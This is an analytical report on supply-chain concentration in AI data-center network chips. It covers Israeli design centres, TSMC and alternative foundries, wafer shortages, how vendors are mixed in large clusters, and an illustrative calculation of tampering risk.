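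A problem that affects all of Israel can disrupt chip design at both Nvidia and Marvell. A war, for example, can take engineers from all of their teams there at once, because many Israelis serve as military reservists. Both companies have engineers in Yokneam, so an attack on the town, or even a long power failure, could interrupt work on Spectrum and Teralynx at the same time.

They also hire from the same small pool of people. CTech's *Nvidia SVP* reports that Nvidia recruited about a thousand engineers in Israel in a single year. That is twice Marvell's entire workforce there. Nvidia also plans a campus with about 10,000 jobs in Kiryat Tivon, near Yokneam, to be built from 2027 to 2031. The Times of Israel reported doubts about the plan when Huang resigned as chief executive on November 12, 2026, but he was back in the job by November 23, according to Ginzburg (2026) on the news site Ynet.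 Huang has said that only 1 to 2 per cent of staff at Nvidia's Israeli center leave each year. If the campus goes ahead, Marvell and Cisco may find it harder to keep their engineers than Nvidia does.

Nvidia warns in its annual report that some countries have restricted business with Israel and companies that operate there. Such restrictions could also cover Cisco and Marvell. Israel could also limit exports of chip designs or technical data, although it has had strong economic reasons not to.

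A government might also pressure engineers or managers at several companies. It would still need people at each one who could get a change past that company's reviewers, but it could use the same laws and threats on all of them. The United States is better placed than Israel to do this because all six companies are headquartered there. A buyer who moves from Spectrum to Tomahawk reduces exposure to Israel but remains at least as exposed to American law.

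### Chip work since October 2023

Nvidia reports that some employees in the region were on active military duty for extended periods during the war that began with Hamas's attack on October 7, 2023, and that their absence caused "limited disruption" to product development or operations. It says the war has had no significant effect on its business so far. Avinatan Or, an Nvidia engineer who worked on Spectrum, spent just over two years as a hostage in Gaza.

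Nvidia makes this statement in its annual report, so it is fairly good evidence that no major project collapsed, but weaker evidence that nothing was late. "Limited" could cover a delay of several weeks, and an outsider couldn't tell because Nvidia doesn't publish its internal schedules.

The hiring figures support Nvidia's account. Globes' *Nvidia's path to stunning success runs through Israel* counted 3,300 employees in Israel in early 2024, or 13 per cent of the company. Nvidia now employs more than 5,000 people there, at least 12 per cent of a much larger workforce. It therefore kept hiring in Israel about as fast as elsewhere, which would have been unlikely if the war had seriously held up the work.

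Gilad Shainer, a senior vice president for networking at Nvidia, told Globes that Mellanox used to release a new generation every three years and that the team now works on an annual schedule. Shainer was promoting the Israeli center, but Nvidia did announce Spectrum-6, ConnectX-9 and BlueField-4 during the war.

Marvell lists the armed conflict in Israel among its risks, and Cisco has kept hiring in Caesarea. Neither company appears to have reported that the war delayed a network chip. Their G300 and T100 chips both came out in 2026, though they might have been finished sooner without the war.

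These companies lost some of their staff for some of the time, which is much easier to manage than losing a whole site. Even if a design center closed, deliveries wouldn't stop immediately, because the foundry already has the masks for current chips. Customers would first notice slower firmware fixes, and later a delay to the next generation of chips. For a company on an annual schedule, losing six months would mean losing half a product cycle.

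## Could the chips be made outside TSMC or outside Taiwan?

A vendor can move its chip to another foundry or have TSMC make it in another country. Staying with TSMC is much easier, because moving to Samsung or Intel requires a new layout and probably takes several years. TSMC already makes 4 nm chips in Arizona and plans to make 3 nm chips there from 2027.

A TSMC plant in Arizona could keep running through an earthquake or a blockade in Taiwan, but it wouldn't help a buyer who distrusts TSMC's cell libraries or staff, or whose vendor is a low-priority TSMC customer. Switching to Samsung or Intel would help with all of these problems, but the buyer would then have to trust a different company's staff and a process the vendor knows less well.

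### Why a second foundry needs a second layout

Most of a switch chip's logic is written as code that doesn't depend on the manufacturing process. Design software can translate it into another foundry's standard cells in days. The memory, the SerDes and the chip's physical layout are much harder to move.

Foundries and their partners design memory blocks for a specific process, and blocks from another foundry differ in size and speed. For example, the buffer in Cisco's G300 would take up about 10 square millimeters more with Samsung's 5 nm memory cell than with TSMC's N3E cell. A small die could easily grow by that much, but Marvell's T100 is already at the reticle limit, so on any less dense process Marvell would have to remove part of the design or split the chip.

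Engineers also have to retune the analog parts of the SerDes for the new foundry's transistors. They make a test chip, measure it and adjust the circuit, and each round includes months of waiting for wafers.

The foundries' newest transistors also differ in structure. TSMC's 3 nm processes use FinFETs, in which the gate covers three sides of a thin silicon fin. In Samsung's 3 nm process, the gate surrounds the silicon. Intel's 18A process also has surrounding gates, and it delivers power through wires on the back of the chip, which TSMC's 3 nm chips don't have. Two processes labeled "3 nm" can therefore need different circuits.

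Once the blocks are ready, engineers place every cell again and check that signals still arrive on time, since the new cells and wires have different delays. The vendor then buys new masks, makes samples and runs them hot and at high voltage, commonly for 1,000 hours, to find early failures. If the contacts have moved, the packager also needs a new substrate.

Splitting a chip into several dies lets a company move only some of them to another foundry. Broadcom could in principle move the core die of Tomahawk 6 to Samsung and keep the SerDes chiplets at TSMC. But each finished chip would then need dies from both foundries, and trouble at either one would stop production. To keep producing when one foundry has trouble, Broadcom would have to qualify every die at both.

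### How long it takes and what it costs

C.C. Wei, who runs TSMC, told analysts in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that adopting a foundry's technology takes about five years. A customer has to learn the technology and try it on test chips, and the foundry has to prepare capacity and ramp up production.

Wei has an interest in making changing foundries sound slow. The five years also include time to build capacity, which matters less for switch chips because they need few wafers. Companies that already know both foundries have moved faster. Nvidia used Samsung's 8 nm process for its 2020 generation of gaming GPUs and TSMC's 4N for the next, in 2022. Apple's A9 was made at both foundries at once, though Apple had to pay for two layouts.

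Huawei had to change foundries after American export rules cut it off from TSMC in September 2020. Three years later, TechInsights found a 7 nm processor made by the Chinese foundry SMIC in a new Huawei phone. SMIC was still developing the process during that time, so a vendor moving to a process already in production could be quicker. Three to five years is a reasonable planning range for a vendor new to a foundry.

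The range includes the time customers need to test the new chip. Broadcom expected testing to take most of a year for Tomahawk 6. Testing a version from another foundry would probably take about as long, because equipment makers would have to retest the electrical behavior of their boards.

The consultancy International Business Strategies has estimated that designing a 5 nm chip costs about $540 million, including software. Moving an existing design to another foundry costs less because the vendor keeps the architecture and most of the software. But the vendor pays again for layout, circuit blocks, masks and testing, so the move could still cost hundreds of millions of dollars. If it cost $200 million and the vendor sold 100,000 chips from the second foundry, the vendor would have to recover $2,000 per chip.

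Changing foundry adds much less cost when the vendor is starting a new generation, because it has to draw a new layout and buy new masks anyway. A large buyer that wants a chip from a second foundry is therefore more likely to get one by asking about the successor to Tomahawk 6 or the G300 than by asking for a second version of the current chip.

### Samsung and Intel as alternatives

TSMC made every switch chip, NIC and DPU from Nvidia, Broadcom, Cisco or Marvell whose foundry is well documented. The foundries for several other chips, including Spectrum-6 and Cisco's P200, are unconfirmed, so Samsung could be making a network chip without an announcement. The four vendors' launch statements and annual reports contain no indication that Samsung or Intel is making one in volume.

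Samsung has the stronger record with outside customers. Nvidia still names Samsung as one of its foundries, and in July 2025 Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract for AI chips from Samsung's new plant in Taylor, Texas. The contract shows that a large American company will trust Samsung with an advanced chip, but it isn't evidence that Samsung's process suits 200 Gb/s SerDes.

Two of the network vendors, Broadcom and Nvidia, have run manufacturing tests at Intel. Reuters reported in September 2024 that Broadcom had tried wafers made on Intel's 18A process and concluded that it wasn't ready for high-volume production. In March 2025 it reported that both companies were running tests at Intel, on trial circuits rather than complete chips. That December it reported that Nvidia had tried 18A and stopped. None of these reports identifies the tests as work on a switch chip, and they may have been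 for accelerators, which both companies also design.

In July 2026 an analyst on TSMC's earnings call said that several American companies were in talks with Samsung and Intel, and Wei answered that there was "no shortcut" for a competitor. *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) reported the same month that TSMC's shortages were pushing demand toward other foundries and packagers. But a vendor that started work on a network chip then would probably not ship it before 2029.

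TSMC is more welcoming to Intel as a packager. Wei said TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting customers' growth, and that he hoped Intel's rival method, EMIB-T, would succeed. A vendor could use EMIB-T to avoid waiting for TSMC's packaging, but TSMC would still make the dies.

Samsung and Intel may also struggle to add capacity quickly, because they buy many of the same machines as TSMC. In July, TSMC said it foresaw no bottleneck in its expansion and was coordinating closely with toolmakers. Shilov (2026) reports in *'Remember his face'* that by December, Wei was blaming the wafer shortage on a shortage of tools. If Wei is right, a vendor can order wafers from a second foundry, but that foundry will also be waiting for equipment from ASML, Lam Research and Applied Materials.

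Elon Musk's planned Terafab project may not create an independent foundry either. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports that TSMC was discussing cooperation with Terafab, but Wei insisted that TSMC operate any shared factory.

### What Huawei lost by leaving TSMC

Huawei is the main example of a company that designs data-center switch chips without access to TSMC. The Next Platform wrote in June 2025 that Huawei's chip division, HiSilicon, had depended on SMIC since 2020, and that SMIC was limited to 7 nm but working toward 5 nm. That puts Huawei two process generations behind Broadcom, Cisco and Marvell, whose newest switch chips are made at 3 nm.

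SMIC has improved since then. In December 2025 TechInsights found that a newer Huawei phone processor used an enhanced SMIC process, but the process was still less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. SMIC can't buy the extreme-ultraviolet machines that its competitors use, so it has to print the finest layers in several passes. Every extra pass takes time and can introduce defects.

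An older process limits the capacity of each chip more than that of the whole network, because designers can combine several chips. Broadcom's 7 nm switch chip, Tomahawk 4, handles 25.6 Tb/s, a quarter of Tomahawk 6's 102.4 Tb/s. Matching one Tomahawk 6 would take twelve Tomahawk 4s. Eight of them would use half their bandwidth for outside connections and the other half to connect to the remaining four. Most packets would then cross three chips instead of one, which would add delay and use more power. Huawei could reduce the penalty by joining several dies in a package, but it would still need more silicon for the same bandwidth.

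The Next Platform expected Huawei to reach 102.4 Tb/s after Broadcom, Cisco, Nvidia, Marvell and the start-up Xsight Labs. It described HiSilicon's general position and didn't identify the process used for any particular Huawei switch chip. A HiSilicon label doesn't prove that SMIC made the chip, because Huawei stockpiled TSMC-made chips before the cutoff. In 2024, TechInsights found a TSMC die in one of Huawei's AI accelerators.

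Huawei's example shows that a well-funded company can build networks without TSMC if it accepts larger and less efficient equipment. It is a poor model for American vendors because SMIC is subject to US export restrictions, and moving from TSMC to SMIC would do little to reduce a buyer's risk of tampering or sudden sanctions. Samsung and Intel have more advanced processes than SMIC, so a vendor that chose one of them would probably lose less performance than Huawei did.

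### What TSMC makes abroad

TSMC's first Arizona plant has made N4 chips in volume since late 2024. N4 is a refinement of N5 with compatible design rules, so the plant suits many current and older network chips. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona* reports that the plant's yields are comparable to those in Taiwan. The city has a stake in the plant's success, but *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the plant now contributes to TSMC's profits, which would be hard with poor yields.

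The second plant will make N3 chips. TSMC finished the building in 2025, and Chen reported that the company would start moving in equipment in the last quarter of 2026. EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026) gives a production target of the third quarter of 2027. Until then, a vendor that wants a 3 nm switch chip from TSMC has to get it from Taiwan.

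The table's last column lists chips that use the same process family. A listing does not mean that TSMC makes the chip at that plant.

| TSMC plant | Process | Status in December 2026 | Network chips in the same process family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first | N4 | In volume production | Spectrum-4, Tomahawk 5, Teralynx 10, Octeon 10, Intel's E2200 |
| Arizona, second | N3 | Building complete, production planned for 2027 | T100, G300 and very probably Tomahawk 6 |
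| Arizona, third | N2 and A16 | Production planned by the end of the decade | None announced |
| Japan, planned 3 nm plant | N3 | In preparation | Same as the second Arizona plant |
| Japan, first, and Germany | Older processes | Mainly for image sensors, cars and industry | None of the current high-speed chips |

The products publicly linked to Arizona are processors. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) says the first plant is making more than 100 million chips for Apple in 2026, and that AMD has validated its fifth-generation EPYC server processors there. Nvidia and TSMC showed the plant's first Blackwell GPU wafer in October 2025. None of these announcements mentions a switch chip, NIC or DPU.

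The Blackwell GPU wafer made in Arizona uses 4NP, the same process as the Blackwell-generation NVLink Switch, so TSMC's Arizona fab can run at least one process that Nvidia uses for network chips. Quantum-X800 is probably a 4N or 4NP chip too, so Nvidia could have it made in Arizona without a new layout. Nvidia would still have to qualify the chip on the new line, as AMD did with EPYC.

EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026) lists Broadcom among the companies whose demand is driving the Arizona project. This is weak evidence that Broadcom will have switch chips made there, because the demand could be for the custom accelerators it also designs.

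Chips cost more to make at TSMC's overseas plants, which the company expects to reduce its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and by 3 to 4 later. TSMC may pass some of the extra cost on to customers, though an American vendor might accept a higher price to avoid tariffs or satisfy a government buyer.

Taiwan will remain the center of TSMC's production for years. TSMC told analysts in July that it was building 13 advanced fabrication and packaging plants there. Even after the announced Arizona plants are finished, the state will have about 30 per cent of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and below, according to the City of Phoenix. TSMC also introduces new processes in Taiwan, so the first chips of each generation will probably still be made there.

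### From a Phoenix wafer to a finished chip

A wafer made in Arizona may still have to go to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC was applying for a permit for its first Arizona packaging plant in January 2026, according to Focus Taiwan, and GeekRadar describes the plant as in early construction in December. For now, a chip that needs CoWoS or COUPE therefore depends on TSMC's packaging lines in Taiwan, wherever its dies are made.

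Amkor could fill part of the gap. In June 2026 it signed a ten-year agreement with TSMC to expand advanced packaging in Arizona (Chen, 2026, *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona*). Amkor said in October 2025 that it expected its own new Arizona plant to begin production in early 2028. TSMC's second Arizona plant could therefore produce 3 nm wafers for several months before either company can package many of them nearby.

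Single-die chips are easier to produce outside Taiwan. TSMC could already make a chip like Tomahawk 5 in Arizona, and Amkor could package it at an existing plant in South Korea. Broadcom hasn't announced such an arrangement, and the substrate might still come from Taiwan, which is a major supplier.

### Competing with accelerators for wafers

TSMC couldn't meet demand for 3 nm wafers at any of its plants in 2026. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) put output at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter and reported that prices could rise by 15 per cent in the second half of the year. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) found that the shortage continued in September. In October, Wei said that the gap was still large and that he couldn't tell whether it would grow or shrink, because customers kept raising their orders.

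Switch chips need only a small part of this output. A wafer holds about 60 dies at the reticle limit, and about 25 would be free of defects at the UCIe Consortium's illustrative defect rate. AMD's example network for 32,000 GPUs uses 1,500 switches. If each switch used a single die of that size, the switches would need about 60 wafers. If each GPU used two, as Nvidia's Rubin does, the GPUs would need about 2,560 wafers, or 43 times as many.

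On the same assumptions, 1 per cent of TSMC's monthly 3 nm output would be enough for 40,000 switch chips, so TSMC could probably supply every network vendor without greatly reducing the supply of accelerators. This also makes Arizona a more promising backup, because its N3 plant could keep switches in production without replacing Taiwan's whole output, provided TSMC and its customers gave switch chips priority and someone could package them.

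But small orders give a vendor little bargaining power. Chen's sources said in September that Nvidia and Apple dominated TSMC's advanced capacity. Wei said in July that TSMC was working with customers to balance the supply of CPUs, GPUs and custom accelerators, but he didn't mention switches. Accelerator makers have a reason to leave capacity for network chips, because accelerators are of little use without a network. Still, each has an incentive to ask for more wafers and hope another company gives some up for switches.

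The effect differs by vendor. Nvidia sells both GPUs and switches, so it can move wafers from GPUs to switches when a switch shortage would delay its racks. Broadcom and Marvell also design custom accelerators, and *MediaTek, Marvell, Broadcom battle for ASIC supply through 2028* (Liu, 2026) describes them as competing for wafers, packaging, substrates and memory. Either could favor its switches or its accelerators. Cisco doesn't sell AI accelerators, so its switches don't compete with them for wafers inside the company, but it also has no accelerator wafers to divert to switches.

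Higher wafer prices matter much less than a shortage. If a 3 nm wafer cost $20,000 and yielded 25 good dies, the wafer cost per die would be $800, and a 15 per cent increase would add $120. That is much less than the cost of leaving thousands of accelerators idle because their switches are late.

The shortage can also spread to 5 nm NICs and DPUs. TSMC is converting some of its 5 nm equipment in Taiwan to make 3 nm chips, and says it can shift capacity among its 7, 5 and 3 nm lines. There is little sign so far that this has reduced 5 nm output. The 5 nm share of wafer revenue fell from 33 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 to 28 per cent in the third, but total revenue rose by 16 per cent, so 5 nm wafer sales stayed roughly level. A vendor that expects the shortage to spare its 5 nm NIC still has reason to ask TSMC how long the line will keep its present capacity.

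TSMC has responded to the shortage by building more 3 nm capacity. TrendForce (2026) reported in April that TSMC doesn't normally expand a node once it has reached its target. It now plans new 3 nm plants in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan, the first of them in Tainan in the first half of 2027. The Arizona and Japan plants would give network vendors more places outside Taiwan to have their next chips made, though all three plants belong to TSMC or its partners.

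A shortage of something other than wafers may delay a particular switch. EconoTimes reports that Broadcom has named optical components and circuit boards as limits on its supply. The article's headline says Broadcom needs more wafers, but the article doesn't quote Broadcom saying so. A second foundry or a plant in Arizona wouldn't fix a shortage of circuit boards, so a buyer whose order is late should ask which part is missing.

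## Does changing protocol or vendor remove a shared dependency?

Changing vendor changes the design team but very probably leaves TSMC as the foundry. A buyer who changes only the protocol, for example by moving from Nvidia's InfiniBand to Nvidia's Ethernet, gets a new switch chip from the same design organization and can often keep the same NICs. Whether a second vendor makes a cluster safer depends on which risks worry the buyer and where in the network the second vendor's chips go.

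### What the largest clusters use

xAI's Colossus cluster runs on Ethernet, but Nvidia supplied both the switches and the NICs. Tom's Hardware, in *Nvidia's Spectrum-X Ethernet to enable the world's largest AI supercomputer*, reported that xAI used Spectrum-4 switches and BlueField-3 SuperNICs for its first 100,000 GPUs and planned to double that number. xAI avoided InfiniBand without avoiding Nvidia.

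Microsoft runs Nvidia networks under both protocols. Buck's *Microsoft Azure Unveils World's First NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Supercomputing Cluster for OpenAI* describes an InfiniBand cluster in which Quantum-X800 switches connect more than 4,600 GPUs. The NICs are probably ConnectX-8, which Nvidia pairs with Quantum-X800 switches in *Gearing Up for the Gigawatt Data Center Age*.

Microsoft's newer Fairwater sites, in Wisconsin and Atlanta, use Ethernet. In *Infinite scale* (2025), Microsoft says that Ethernet and SONiC, its own operating system for switches, help it avoid vendor lock-in by letting it use commodity hardware. Converge Digest reported in *Microsoft Deploys Spectrum-X Ethernet and Blackwell GPUs at Fairwater* (2025) that Microsoft was installing Nvidia's Spectrum-X switches there. SONiC makes it easier for Microsoft to change switch vendors later, but the switches already installed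 are still Nvidia's.

OpenAI has published the most detail about mixed networks. It developed a protocol called Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) with AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia, and announced it in *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training*. MRC is a version of RDMA that spreads each transfer over many routes and stops using a route when packets go missing.

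*Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes four clusters that use MRC. Cluster A, where OpenAI ran a training job on 50,000 GPUs, has Nvidia ConnectX-8 NICs and both Nvidia Spectrum-4 and Broadcom Tomahawk 5 switches. Cluster B has ConnectX-8 NICs and Nvidia Spectrum-5 switches. The other two are small test systems with Tomahawk 5 switches. One has 64 GPUs with AMD Pollara NICs, and the other has 16 servers with Broadcom Thor Ultra NICs.

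MRC makes it easier to mix switch vendors because the switches do less of the routing. The sending NIC writes the whole route into each packet's address, and each switch along the way looks up the next step in a table that almost never changes. The engineers had to add support for this routing to Nvidia's switches and, with Arista's help, to Broadcom-based ones.

*The Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) Transport* (Sivaramu, Tootoonchian and Wang, 2026) presents MRC as an open protocol, and AMD, Broadcom and Nvidia have all built it into their NICs. This could eventually make it easier to mix NICs from different vendors, but so far each of the four clusters uses a single model. A common protocol also creates a new shared dependency, because a mistake in the specification could appear in all three companies' NICs.

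Meta has the widest documented choice of switch chips. In *OCP Summit 2025* (2025), it lists three 51.2 Tb/s switches, based on Broadcom's Tomahawk 5, Cisco's G200 and Nvidia's Spectrum-4, so it can order from three design teams. But Tomahawk 5 and Spectrum-4 are both made on TSMC's 5 nm process family, and the G200 probably is too. All three switches also run Meta's FBOSS operating system, and the Nvidia switch reuses the Broadcom switch's system design. Meta doesn't say there which vendors' chips go into Prometheus, its gigawatt-scale cluster.

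Amazon uses its own NICs for its own accelerators. SemiAnalysis's *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* describes Nitro-v6 NICs connected to whichever switches give Amazon the lowest total cost, but doesn't name the maker of the switch chips. According to AWSInsider's *AWS Says Project Rainier Ushers New Era of AI Training Superclusters* (2025), Anthropic trains models on an earlier Amazon cluster, Project Rainier, which uses the same kind of networking, called Elastic Fabric Adapter.

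SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI's cluster at Amazon, by contrast, uses MRC and ConnectX-8, the Nvidia NIC that OpenAI also uses in its large MRC clusters. Renting from a second cloud company gave OpenAI a second operator and other buildings, but not a second NIC design.

### Google's mirrors

Google has removed some switch chips by building a router into each of its TPU accelerators, which lets TPUs in the same pod pass packets to one another (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026, *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*). A pod of the Ironwood generation has 9,216 TPUs.

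Electrical cables connect 64 TPUs in a rack as a cube, with four TPUs along each edge. Each of the cube's six faces has 16 optical links, and these 96 links lead to optical circuit switches. Inside each switch, tiny movable mirrors direct light from one fiber into another. The mirrors take milliseconds to move, which is far too slow to route each packet, so Google uses them to set up connections between racks and leaves packet routing to the TPUs. *TPU v4* (2023) compares the optical switch to a plugboard that lets the operator skip failed units.

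The mirrors reduce risk because they don't need TSMC's newest processes and can't read the data they reflect. Someone who controlled them could still cut a link or connect the wrong racks. The routing circuits have moved into the TPU, so they depend on the TPU's designers and its foundry, which is very probably TSMC.

Google still needs packet switches between pods. *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026) describes a two-layer network that can connect 134,000 TPUs, but doesn't name the maker of its switch chips or NICs.

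| Cluster or network | Switch chips | NICs |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, Colossus | Nvidia Spectrum-4 | Nvidia BlueField-3 |
| Microsoft, InfiniBand cluster for OpenAI | Nvidia Quantum-X800 | Probably Nvidia ConnectX-8 |
| Microsoft, Fairwater | Nvidia Spectrum-X, at least in part | Unconfirmed |
| OpenAI and Microsoft, Cluster A | Nvidia Spectrum-4 and Broadcom Tomahawk 5 | Nvidia ConnectX-8 |
| OpenAI and Microsoft, Cluster B | Nvidia Spectrum-5 | Nvidia ConnectX-8 |
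| Meta, 51.2 Tb/s switches | Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia | Several vendors |
| Amazon, Trainium3 clusters | Unconfirmed | Amazon Nitro-v6 |
| OpenAI's cluster at Amazon | Unconfirmed | Nvidia ConnectX-8 |
| Google, inside a TPU pod | Router in each TPU, plus optical circuit switches | None needed |
| Google, between pods (Virgo) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

Araujo and colleagues don't match their cluster letters to sites, so Cluster A or B may be part of Fairwater.

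### How many chips does a change replace?

Suppose a company wants to connect 131,072 accelerators at 800 Gb/s each, with enough capacity for all of them to send at full speed at once. It builds a tree of switches with *k* ports each. Below the top layer, each switch uses half its ports for links down toward the accelerators and half for links up, so *N* endpoints need 2*N*/*k* switches per layer. Top-layer switches use all their ports for downward links, so that layer needs only *N*/*k*. A tree with *L* layers therefore needs *N*(2*L* − 1)/*k* switches. It can support at most 2(*k*/2)ᴸ endpoints, a formula that Patel and colleagues also give.

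The newest Ethernet chips have 512 ports of 200 Gb/s. A two-layer network of them supports 131,072 endpoints and needs 768 chips, 512 as leaves and 256 as spines. Each accelerator gets only 200 Gb/s from this network, so the company builds four of them as separate planes and connects every NIC to all four, which takes 3,072 chips in total. Del Vecchio told The Next Platform that going from 200 to 800 Gb/s with Tomahawk 6 also takes four times as many switches.

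Quantum-X800 chips have 144 ports of 200 Gb/s. Two layers support only 10,368 endpoints, so the company needs a third, which adds two more switches to the longest route. Each plane takes about 4,550 chips, and four planes take about 18,200, nearly six times as many as with Ethernet. The difference comes from the chip's bandwidth, which is less than a third of that of the newest Ethernet chips, rather than from the protocol itself.

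The same formula gives the number of older Ethernet chips the company would need.

| Switch chip | Ports per chip | Layers | Planes | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 102.4 Tb/s Ethernet, such as Tomahawk 6 | 512 at 200 Gb/s | 2 | 4 | 3,072 |
| 51.2 Tb/s Ethernet, such as Tomahawk 5 | 512 at 100 Gb/s | 2 | 8 | 6,144 |
| 28.8 Tb/s InfiniBand, Quantum-X800 | 144 at 200 Gb/s | 3 | 4 | About 18,200 |
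| 25.6 Tb/s Ethernet, such as Tomahawk 4 | 256 at 100 Gb/s | 3 | 8 | 20,480 |

Araujo and colleagues describe the arrangement in the second row. They calculate that it needs three-fifths as many switches and two-thirds as many optical parts as a single-plane, three-layer network of the same capacity.

A buyer could avoid a shortage of 3 nm wafers by using older switch chips, but would still depend on TSMC, which also makes Tomahawk 4 and Tomahawk 5. Replacing the 3 nm chips would take twice as many Tomahawk 5 chips, which are made on the 5 nm family, or almost seven times as many 7 nm Tomahawk 4 chips. Large networks of older switches are practical. SemiAnalysis calculates that Amazon could connect 524,288 accelerators with three layers of 12.8 Tb/s switches by using 100 Gb/s ports.

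At one NIC per accelerator, the company needs 131,072 NICs whichever switch it chooses. NICs make up 98 per cent of the network chips in the 102.4 Tb/s network, so changing only the switch vendor leaves nearly all of them unchanged. A count of chips understates the importance of the switches, since each can carry 128 times as much traffic as a NIC. But every message between servers must pass through two NICs, which handle the data before any encryption and after any decryption.

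### Four builds at five levels

The next table compares four ways to build the network with recent chips.

| Level | Nvidia InfiniBand: Quantum-X800 and ConnectX-9 | Nvidia Ethernet: Spectrum-6 and ConnectX-9 | Broadcom and Nvidia: Tomahawk 6 and ConnectX-9 | Cisco or Marvell with AMD: G300 or T100, and Vulcano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design team | Nvidia for both | Nvidia for both | Broadcom for switches, Nvidia for NICs | Cisco or Marvell for switches, AMD for NICs |
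| Foundry | TSMC, very probably for switches and probably for NICs | TSMC, probably for both | TSMC, very probably for switches and probably for NICs | TSMC for switches, probably also for NICs |
| Process family | Switches probably 5 nm. NICs unknown | Unknown | Switches 3 nm. NICs unknown | Switches 3 nm. NICs unknown |
| Plant | Unknown | Unknown | Switches very probably from Taiwan, site unknown. NICs unknown | Switches from Taiwan, site unknown. NICs unknown |
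| Packaging line | Unknown | SPIL for switches with built-in optics, site unknown. Others unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The two Nvidia builds use different protocols and switch chips. The chips may also be made on different process families, which could help in a shortage. If Quantum-X800 is a 5 nm-family chip and Spectrum-6 is a 3 nm chip, a shortage of 3 nm wafers would delay only the Ethernet build.

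The third build uses a second design company for the switches. Part of OpenAI's Cluster A is an example from the previous generation, with Tomahawk 5 switches and ConnectX-8 NICs. Nvidia still supplies the chip at every endpoint.

Only the fourth build has no Nvidia chips in the scale-out network. No published account appears to describe a large cluster that combines Cisco or Marvell switches with AMD NICs. The closest system Araujo and colleagues describe is the 64-GPU test cluster, which has AMD NICs but Broadcom switches.

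A buyer who chooses the fourth build to avoid Broadcom as well could still have Broadcom switches within the accelerator racks, even with Cisco switches between them. SemiAnalysis, in *AMD Advancing AI*, expected AMD's MI400 racks to use Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 for the scale-up network.

Where the plant or packaging line is unknown, a cautious buyer would assume that two products share it until the vendors show otherwise.

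### What a second vendor protects against

A second vendor helps most against a dishonest or careless design team. A circuit hidden in Broadcom's switch design stays in Broadcom's products, because Broadcom's engineers can't edit Nvidia's files. This protection is valuable because Rekhi and colleagues rank the designer as the most dangerous insider. It doesn't cover parts that both companies get from the same outside supplier, such as a licensed circuit block.

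Changing vendor helps less against someone at a foundry that both vendors use. That person would have to alter each vendor's layout separately, which takes more work and gives others more chances to notice. But one breach of the foundry's systems may expose many customers' layouts, and a doctored cell library like the one in *LIB-TRAP* could reach both vendors' chips.

Honest mistakes are far more common than sabotage, and a second vendor can help with these too. Araujo and colleagues have seen switches that appeared healthy but had stopped forwarding packets. They cite a three-month study of 180,000 data-center switches that attributed 17 per cent of failures to software bugs. A second chip vendor helps with these bugs only if the second switch runs different software. Meta runs FBOSS on all three of its 51.2 Tb/s switches, so a bug in the code they share could affect all of them.

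A halt at a shared plant stops deliveries from both vendors. Installed switches and NICs keep working, so the immediate problem is getting parts for expansion and repair. Keeping spares helps more than adding a second vendor that depends on the same plant. In the example network, a 5 per cent reserve would be about 150 switch chips and 6,550 NICs.

A second vendor does help when only one company has a supply problem. According to SemiAnalysis, Amazon designed the scale-up network in its Trainium3 racks around an Astera Labs switch chip but planned for a Broadcom chip as a backup. The Broadcom chip has 144 lanes instead of 160, so Amazon had to plan different wiring for it in advance. A buyer who starts that work only when a shortage begins may not finish before the shortage ends.

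### An illustration with invented probabilities

Nobody knows how likely it is that someone has tampered with a given vendor's network chips. The numbers here are made up to show how shared and separate risks combine.

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance, *s*, that an attack on something both vendors share, such as the foundry, compromises the chips of both. If that doesn't happen, suppose each vendor has a separate 5 per cent chance, *v*, of having its own chips compromised.

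With one vendor, the chance of compromise is *s* + (1 − *s*)*v*, or 6.0 per cent. With two, the chance that both are compromised is *s* + (1 − *s*)*v*², or 1.2 per cent. But the chance that at least one is compromised rises to *s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − (1 − *v*)²), or 10.7 per cent, because an attacker can try two companies.

| Suppliers | Chance that every vendor is compromised | Chance that at least one is |
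|---|---|---|
| One vendor | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Two vendors, one foundry | 1.2% | 10.7% |
| Two vendors, two foundries | 0.4% | 11.5% |

In the last row, each vendor has its own foundry, with a separate 1 per cent risk. Most of the 1.2 per cent in the row above comes from the shared foundry. Adding a third vendor at the same foundry would barely reduce that figure, because it can't fall below 1 per cent, whereas using a second foundry cuts it by about two-thirds.

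The first column matters to a company that wants to keep its service running, if either vendor's equipment can handle the full workload alone. If the company discovers a hidden shutdown circuit in one vendor's switches, it can turn them off and use the other vendor's.

The second column matters for keeping data secret. If a company sends the same model weights through both vendors' equipment, an attacker needs to read them in only one place. Adding a vendor then raises the risk from 6.0 to 10.7 per cent.

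The calculation assumes that the vendors' separate risks are independent. But the two may hire from the same pool of engineers, license the same circuits or answer to the same government, any of which would raise the 1.2 per cent figure. "Compromised" covers everything from a circuit that never activates to one that leaks every packet.

### Where the second vendor's chips go

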